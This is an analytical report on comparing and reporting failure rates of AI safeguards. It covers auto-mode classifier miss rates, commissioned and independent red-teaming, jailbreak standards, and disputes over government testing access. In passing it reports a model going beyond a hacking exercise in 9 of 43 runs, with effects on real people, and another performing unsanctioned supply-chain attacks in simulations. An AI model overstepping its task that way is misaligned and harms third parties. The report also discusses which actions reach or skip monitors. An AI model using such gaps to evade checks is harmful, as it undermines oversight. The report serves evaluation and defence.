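Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. For example, it can now check whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination. Apollo retested the classifier on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Across the shared and held-out sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

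Suppose the old version missed 120 of 1,000 held-out attacks, the same 12%. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. It would therefore miss 60 of the 120 and about 18 of the other 880, or 7.8% of the total. That is close to the combined 7%, so the repair probably worked almost as well on new attacks as on the ones Anthropic had studied.

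The repair would help less on easier cases. If the old version had missed only 40 of the 1,000 attacks, the same proportions would give 20 newly caught and about 19 newly missed, so the miss rate would barely change. We therefore can't assume that the repair reduced misses on real traffic by a similar proportion. Anthropic warned against treating the 7% as a real-traffic rate partly because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures and they were "more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted".

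Anthropic doesn't give false-block rates from before and after the repair, so we can't rule out that the classifier simply became stricter, although extra facts about an upload's destination could plausibly reduce both kinds of error. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), published in July, lists overblocking among the problems that monitor developers have to consider, but contains no error rates. Anthropic published the rates more than three weeks later.

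### When the product changes between tests

The pilot also shows how much a result can depend on when the test is run. The 12% and 7% figures are each correct for the version Apollo tested at the time.

Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code with Codex was already partly out of date when it was published on 7 August. Trajectory Labs had tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July, and found a 5.83% attack success rate for Codex. Anthropic noted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic check the week before publication, and that this could change the results.

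Claude Code was changing as well. The attack that veganmosfet published on 12 August targeted version 2.1.228, and by November Yang and colleagues were testing version 2.1.311. The attacks also differed, so updates alone can't explain why one test had no successes in 720 attempts and another had six in ten. Isolating the effect of an update would require running the same attack on both versions.

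The version number may not fully identify the safeguard, because Anthropic could presumably change a check that runs on its own servers without updating the software on the user's computer.

Newer versions aren't always safer. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra did not refuse most of the biology requests that older OpenAI models had refused. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

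A developer can respond to almost any unfavourable result by saying that the product has changed since the test, which may be true but doesn't show that the change fixed the problem. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need continued access to older models so that others can repeat their tests. This access would also let outsiders check whether an update changed the result.

### The dispute over UK AISI's access

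Governments have had some of the deepest outside access to AI safeguards, but developers provide it voluntarily. In September 2026, UK AISI lost early access to some new models.

In July, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that investigators found no real-world harm and that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations.

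The incident is a stronger argument for tighter control of tests with the safeguards off than for stopping those tests, because better isolation would address the same danger. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends not letting security concerns hinder safety-critical evaluation.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to UK AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said the model was available only to some US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to expand access. This doesn't fully explain the decision, because UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, which, as Ticong points out, was also limited to selected US organisations.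 The July incident may have played a part, but there is no public evidence that it did. The British government said only that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and other companies.

Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the publicly available Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. UK AISI could therefore still test Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer. But it would be testing with the safeguards on, and too late for Anthropic to fix any problems before release.

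The dispute then widened to include OpenAI. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that a British official confirmed the report and that both companies declined to comment. The only stated reason came from a senior US official, who said that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

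That statement doesn't fit easily with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) says the institute tested the model before its public release, with the cyber classifiers turned off. The two accounts are compatible only if the US government had finished its review by then.

The Trump administration soon reversed its request, so companies could again share models with the institute before release, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Straits Times article doesn't say whether Anthropic then handed over Mythos 5.1. On 1 December, AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which means OpenAI has given the institute more than public access to at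 least one newer model. Those tests may have taken place before or after the model's release in November.

Interruptions like this make failure rates harder to compare over time. UK AISI's best-known evidence that safeguards are improving is that its team needs longer to break newer models. If the team had less access to a newer model than to an older one, the reduced access, rather than a stronger safeguard, could explain some of the extra time.

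### Whether to rely on commissioned evaluators

Commissioned evaluators can examine things the public can't. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the details needed to judge a company's safety claims are legitimately confidential, and that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors under controlled terms. A commissioned evaluator can also report a flaw privately and check the fix, as Apollo did.

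The main objection is that the developer chooses the evaluator, pays the fee and controls the access. An evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason not to embarrass a client. In its article about the pilot, Apollo invites other developers of monitors to get in touch about similar tests. Apollo also sells its own monitoring product, Watcher. This isn't evidence that Apollo softened its findings, and a company that sells monitors might equally benefit from showing that other companies' monitors fail. But readers can't weigh these incentives properly without knowing the contract's terms.

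The details of a test can also raise doubts even when no one has acted in bad faith. In the Trajectory Labs comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at high effort. It's unclear whether this helped either side, but a test commissioned by OpenAI might have used different settings.

Government bodies avoid the problem of payment, but the events of September show that they still depend on the developer's consent and on politics. Independent researchers who use the public product can publish without permission, but they usually know less about what they are testing.

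Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including Apollo and METR, and might benefit if demand for audits grew, but these rules would restrict their own employers too. The paper places the best current practice at the lowest of its four levels of assurance, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.

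For now, the most trustworthy results are those that go against the publisher's interest, such as Anthropic's 17% miss rate or FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. A commissioned test that finds failures is good evidence that they existed, whoever paid for it, but one that finds none deserves less weight unless the evaluator was free to choose the attacks and publish the result either way.

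## What a report must state for results to be comparable

Ji and colleagues published the reason for every label in their test of auto mode, so anyone can recalculate their 81% miss rate under a different labelling rule. Outsiders can't do this for Anthropic's 17% figure, because Anthropic described the 52 actions behind it but did not publish them. Several groups have proposed rules for what a safety test should disclose, but most of the official ones cover tests of what a model can do and leave out tests of its safeguards.

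### What researchers ask for

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for comparing attack success rates. Testers should write down exactly what they are measuring, for example as a probabilistic threat model. They should compare only probabilities that bear on their claim. They should check that answering each "harmful" request would count as a failure under their own criterion. They should also report the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method.

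The second recommendation would have ruled out the comparison between the best of 392 answers and a single answer. But readers can spot such a mismatch only if the paper explains how the rate was calculated, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define the rate ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code. Correcting the mistake later is often impossible unless the testers logged every attempt in detail. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing logs were not enough.

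Wan and colleagues give more specific advice about the judge. Testers should describe their criterion for harm, including whether an answer counts because the model complied or because the answer could do damage. They should choose a judge that fits this criterion and, where possible, check it against a small human-labelled sample. They should also report what the labellers know about the subject, since someone who can't program may not be able to tell whether code would work. Finally, they should publish the judge's prompt, model version and cutoff, and consider reporting results from a second judge.

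Both papers deal mainly with attacks on chatbots. For action monitors, Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a miss rate describe the labelling rule, the limits users stated in their requests, and the information the checker received about each target.

Their results show why the last item matters. When they gave the checking models only the rules and the commands, the models missed 60% of the unauthorised job cancellations, because a command alone doesn't show whose job it cancels. Adding the results of earlier commands lowered the miss rate to 4%. Codex's checker receives shortened versions of these results and can look things up, while the checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code do neither. Two products could therefore have very different miss rates on the same actions even if their checkers reasoned equally well.

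None of these recommendations covers who paid for the test, or how many dangerous actions bypassed the safeguard altogether.

### Proposals for whole safeguards

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is sufficient. The evidence can come from tests of single components or of everything combined, and AISI wants third parties to gather or review it. AISI also suggests publishing the developer's final justification, with redactions if necessary. An accompanying template turns the principles into a list of questions.

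A developer that followed these steps would have to name the attacker and the part of the system tested, details that many published results leave vague. But the steps are meant to establish whether a safeguard meets the developer's own requirements, so two developers with different requirements could follow every step and still publish rates that aren't comparable.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, explicitly aims to allow comparison between companies. It recommends that developers use shared benchmarks, break results down by type of biological risk, and publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests. It also recommends assessing each major way of deploying a model separately, since customers with special access may have weaker safeguards than the public. Separate assessments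 would help with cases like GPT-6.2 Astra, whose refusal rate in one test depended on whether the biology classifiers were on. The report covers only biological misuse, and acknowledges that today's evaluations don't cover the full range of safeguards, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard goes further by specifying the attacks themselves. The standard, which Timm and colleagues published with their leaderboard results, defines a set of common jailbreak techniques and a method for combining them. To meet it, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily discovered attack of this kind from reliably getting usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues chose this level because several companies already use publicly described defences that can reach it.

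The standard removes several causes of disagreement because every model faces attacks from the same set, through the same kind of access, with the same judge. Timm and colleagues also checked whether the judge's errors differed between models, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. The judge missed 24.7% of the successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% of those on Grok 4.3, so its misses should not distort a comparison between those two. The check is less informative about the Claude and GPT models because attacks on them rarely succeeded.

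A failure under this standard is stronger evidence than a pass, because the judge misses failures more often than it reports false ones. The first version of the standard also leaves out adaptive attacks, agents and false blocks. Timm and colleagues accept that a model can pass and still be insecure.

The industry group MLCommons has proposed a different common measure, the "Resilience Gap". Testers measure how safely a system responds to ordinary test prompts, then apply publicly known jailbreaks and calculate the drop. The gap can mislead if reported alone. In an invented example, system A responds safely 98% of the time without jailbreaks and 88% with them, while system B goes from 75% to 70%. System B has the smaller gap, but it gives unsafe responses more than twice as often under attack. A report would need to give both rates as well as the gap.

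### Official standards

*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities. Its first version has 28 criteria and covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, not safeguard tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to reports on three models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available, and each contained useful information that the others left out. Applying a similar checklist to reports of safeguard tests would probably reveal similar omissions.

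The most closely related document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of general guidance by the U.S. AI Safety Institute (later CAISI). In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about running benchmarks. A NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) shows how statistical models can separate different sources of uncertainty in a benchmark score, such as differences in difficulty between questions. That method would also suit safeguard tests in which some scenarios are much harder than others.

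ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's newest draft, which sets out a four-stage method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. This may make results more relevant to each organisation but could make them harder to compare across organisations.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government bodies that work on AI evaluation. Its ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) explicitly excludes safeguard tests and red-teaming, even simple automated tests of whether a model refuses. It also excludes the interpretation of results.

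Some of the network's advice still applies. It wants testers to score every model's outputs the same way, but lets them prompt each model differently when they are measuring the most that model can do. By the same reasoning, two teams attacking a safeguard should use the same judge and success criterion, but each should adapt its attacks to the system it is testing. Requiring identical attacks would make the test more uniform but bring back the weaknesses of a fixed attack set.

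The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a legal requirement, because companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the network, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must support the conclusion drawn from it, the conclusion must hold outside the test, and someone else must be able to get the same result. METR (2025) has published a template for company safety frameworks, and an earlier version followed a draft of the code. The template has headings for the effectiveness of safeguards, independent external assessors and the contents of reports on each model. These requirements are sensible but too general to settle how many attempts an attacker gets or whether an edit that skips the classifier counts as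 a miss.

### What US companies have agreed to

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with President Trump in September 2026. On 3 December, they agreed to the first deadlines. Each company has until 31 December to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum standards for internal safety controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies are also to publish a roadmap of technical controls by the end of the year, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity (CFi.CN, 2026, *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) mentions a January date for board reviews.

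Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is not binding, and Faisal mentions no penalties for missing a date. None of the announced deadlines concerns how auditors should report a safeguard's failure rate. An auditor could therefore satisfy the commitment with a private report, or with a single percentage that no one can compare with other results. The companies could still include reporting rules in the January standards, preferably before six auditors each settle on a different format.

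### A one-page reporting form

The form below combines these proposals. "Added" marks anything that comes from no proposal and follows instead from the differences between published results.

| Item | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System | Software and model versions, test dates, and which safeguards were on | *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* for the deployment; versions and dates added |
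| Coverage | Share of dangerous cases that reached the safeguard | Added |
| Cases and labels | Source of the cases, labelling rule, limits stated in the requests, what the checker received, and results for each type of case | Yang and colleagues; results by type added for action monitors |
| Attacker | Knowledge, access and budget; whether the attacker revised failed attacks | Chouldechova and colleagues for the attacker's conditions; revision added |
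| Attempts | Number for each goal, and the rule for combining them | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Judge | Criterion, prompt, version, cutoff, and error rates for each system | Wan and colleagues; Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Both errors | Miss rate and false-block rate on similar cases | *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* for false blocks; similar cases added |
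| Counts | Numbers behind each percentage, number of independent tasks or scenarios, and an interval based on that number | Added |
| Tester | Who chose, paid for and controlled the test, and who could stop publication | Brundage and colleagues for financial ties; right to stop publication added |

Testers should give the attacker's budget in queries and hours as well as dollars, and explain how they chose the attacks. In November 2026, AISI published a case study showing that the choice of attack policy (the strategy the simulated attacker follows) can make a monitor's evaluation misleading.

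"Not applicable" and "not measured" are acceptable answers, but they mean different things. A test of honest mistakes has no attacker, so the attacker's budget doesn't apply, whereas an unmeasured false-block rate is a gap in the evidence.

### The form filled in for the 17% and the 81%

| Item | Anthropic: 17% | Ji and colleagues: 81% |
|---|---|---|
| System | Auto mode's classifier on Sonnet 4.6, March 2026 | Auto mode as a whole, with the agent on Sonnet 4.6, April 2026; software version not stated |
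| Coverage | No figure given | 64% of unauthorised actions |
| Cases and labels | 52 real actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged; also used in tuning | Actions arising from 128 deliberately ambiguous requests; labels based on a list of permitted targets and, in some cases, on method |
| Attacker | None | None |
| Attempts | Counted single actions | Counted single actions, with one run per task |
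| Judge | People; no error rate given | Claude Opus; a person agreed with 44 of 50 labels |
| Both errors | About 9 of 52 missed; 0.4% false blocks, but on ordinary tool calls | 115 of 142 missed; 22 of 111 authorised actions blocked |
| Counts | 9% to 30%, if the actions are independent | 74% to 87%, if the actions are independent |
| Tester | The developer, which decided what to publish | Outside researchers, without a commission from Anthropic |

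Readers can use the published counts to remove some of these differences. Leaving out the file edits that skipped the classifier lowers the miss rate from 81.0% to 70.3%, and labelling actions only by their targets lowers it to about 78%. With both changes, the miss rate is between 61% (40 of 66 unauthorised actions), if none of the 24 relabelled misses had skipped the classifier, and 71% (64 of 90), if all of them had.

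Even 61% is twice the upper end of the interval for Anthropic's result, so the part of the system tested and the rule about method can't account for most of the gap.

The intervals in the table also need widening to allow for similar actions within a session. If each session contributes m actions and the correlation between them is r, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent actions is:

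effective number = actions ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each session in the AmPermBench test produced two unauthorised actions (m = 2) with a correlation of 0.5 (r = 0.5). The 142 actions would then count as about 95 independent ones, and the interval would widen from 74–87% to 72–88%. The correction makes little difference here, but it would matter more for the Trajectory Labs test, which ran each scenario ten times. The real values of m and r could be calculated from the records of each session.

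Detailed logs would also let readers adjust for the number of attempts in attack tests. Suppose one tester makes ten attempts at a goal and succeeds twice, while another tester allows only five attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten logged attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimated success rate within five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. This works only if the attacker doesn't learn between attempts. Otherwise, a reader would need to check whether any of the first five attempts succeeded. Neither method shows what would have happened with 50 attempts, because the log contains only ten.

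The largest remaining difference between the 17% and the 81% is the choice of cases. Removing it would require a new test rather than a recalculation, because outsiders can't sort Anthropic's 52 actions into clear and ambiguous ones. Comparing the false-block rates would also require a new test, because only Ji and colleagues measured theirs on authorised actions that closely resembled unauthorised ones.

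### Running each other's cases

In the best such test, Anthropic and an outside team would run each other's cases on the same version of auto mode. Nobody appears to have done this, although Apollo Research's pilot had some of the elements, including a held-out set of attacks.

Anthropic would first have to freeze the agent, the software, the classifier's model and prompt, and any checks that run on Anthropic's servers. The two sides would then exchange labelling rules and apply both sets of rules to every action. Each test set should also include legitimate actions that resemble the dangerous ones, so that a stricter classifier can't look better just by blocking more.

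Testers could replay recorded actions without running them, as Yang and colleagues did, which would keep the actions identical and prevent any damage. They should replay each action several times, because Claude Code's classifier doesn't always give the same answer. They should also replay every action with the user's limits stated in the request, to separate missing information from bad judgment. Running the complete tasks as well would show how many dangerous actions never reach the classifier.

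Suppose the test produced these miss rates, all of them invented:

| | Developer's labelling rule | Outsider's labelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's cases | 17% | 25% |
| Outsider's cases | 60% | 78% |

The gap between the developer's usual result and the outsider's is 61 points. Changing the cases first raises the miss rate from 17% to 60%, and changing the labels then adds 18 points. If the labels change first, they add 8 points and the cases then add 53. The cases would therefore account for 43 to 53 points of the gap and the labels for 8 to 18, depending on the order. A range like this is less misleading than a single share, because the effect of a labelling rule depends on which cases it applies to.

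Anthropic's half would need roughly 220 independent dangerous actions, not 52, to measure a miss rate near 17% to within about five percentage points. Drawing sessions at random would give better evidence about everyday risk, but the testers would then have to search many harmless sessions to find that many dangerous actions.

The original actions come from Anthropic employees' work and may contain confidential code. Anthropic could run the test on its own machines while an outside observer checks the version and the counts, or a third party could hold both sets. The outsiders' set is easier to share, since other researchers have already used AmPermBench. Both sides should agree before the test to publish every result.

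When a test involves attacks, exchanging old ones would not show what an adaptive attacker could do, so each team should also get the same number of queries and the same time to develop new attacks on the frozen version. One judge should score both teams' attacks.

### Publishing details without helping attackers

Some details of a safeguard test are dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak is the obvious example, but a coverage figure can also help an attacker if the report describes which actions go unchecked.

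Most of the form carries little of this risk, because the number of attempts, the judge's error rates and the tester's funding source wouldn't help anyone get past a classifier. The sensitive material can go in a confidential annex. Timm and colleagues gave the developers an unredacted report, then published a redacted one. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted version. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes tiers of reporting for biology tests, where similar concerns arise.

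A confidential annex requires the public to trust whoever reads it, and a developer could use it to hide an embarrassing result by labeling the result dangerous. To guard against this, the developer can let an outside reader of the annex confirm publicly that the redactions don't change the reported rates.

Keeping details from attackers also does little good if those details don't reach the people who can fix the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, even though the companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Confidential annexes would work better if researchers had such a channel.

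### Tuning a safeguard to the test

Once a standard specifies which attacks to use, developers can train their safeguards to block those attacks and little else. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreak methods instead of copying the exact prompts because they expect companies to patch widely circulated jailbreaks. A measure built entirely on public attacks, such as the one from MLCommons, is more exposed to this problem.

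The objection applies more to a fixed list of attacks than to a fixed reporting format, because two testers can describe their cases in the same way without using the same cases. Even with a standard set of techniques, a tester can create new attacks each time by drawing a new sample of combinations from FAR.AI's building blocks. A developer that learned to block every combination would have made a real improvement, though only against that family of techniques.

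Testers can also keep some attacks secret, as FAR.AI did. If a safeguard misses 3% of the public attacks and 15% of equally difficult secret ones, the difference suggests that the developer tuned it to the public set. A secret set doesn't stay secret forever, because testers usually have to send the attacks through the developer's servers, where the developer could record them and use them in training. Testers could reduce this risk by replacing the set after each major test or by having the developer agree in the contract not to use the logs.

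### The cost for small testers

Unlike a large company, an independent researcher with one working attack and a few hundred dollars cannot label thousands of actions or run each scenario many times. A demanding standard might give companies an excuse to dismiss the researcher's findings. The international network also recognises that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

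Much of the form takes almost no effort to fill in because the tester already knows the facts, such as the version, the number of attempts and who paid. Human labels, repeated runs and measurements of false blocks take more work, but small testers can leave them out if they also limit their claims. Rehberger's 15 runs, for example, were enough to show that an attack on auto mode worked.

Checking a small sample of labels is also practical. One person reviewed 50 labels for Ji and colleagues and agreed with 88% of them, which gives an interval of about 76% to 94% for the agreement rate. Timm and colleagues labelled 600 answers and had a second person label a fifth of them. This is a better check, but it took five people.

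Developers could cover some of the remaining costs of small independent tests by offering free queries and keeping old versions available. They would need to do this without asking for control over the results, because that control would make the tests commissioned rather than independent.
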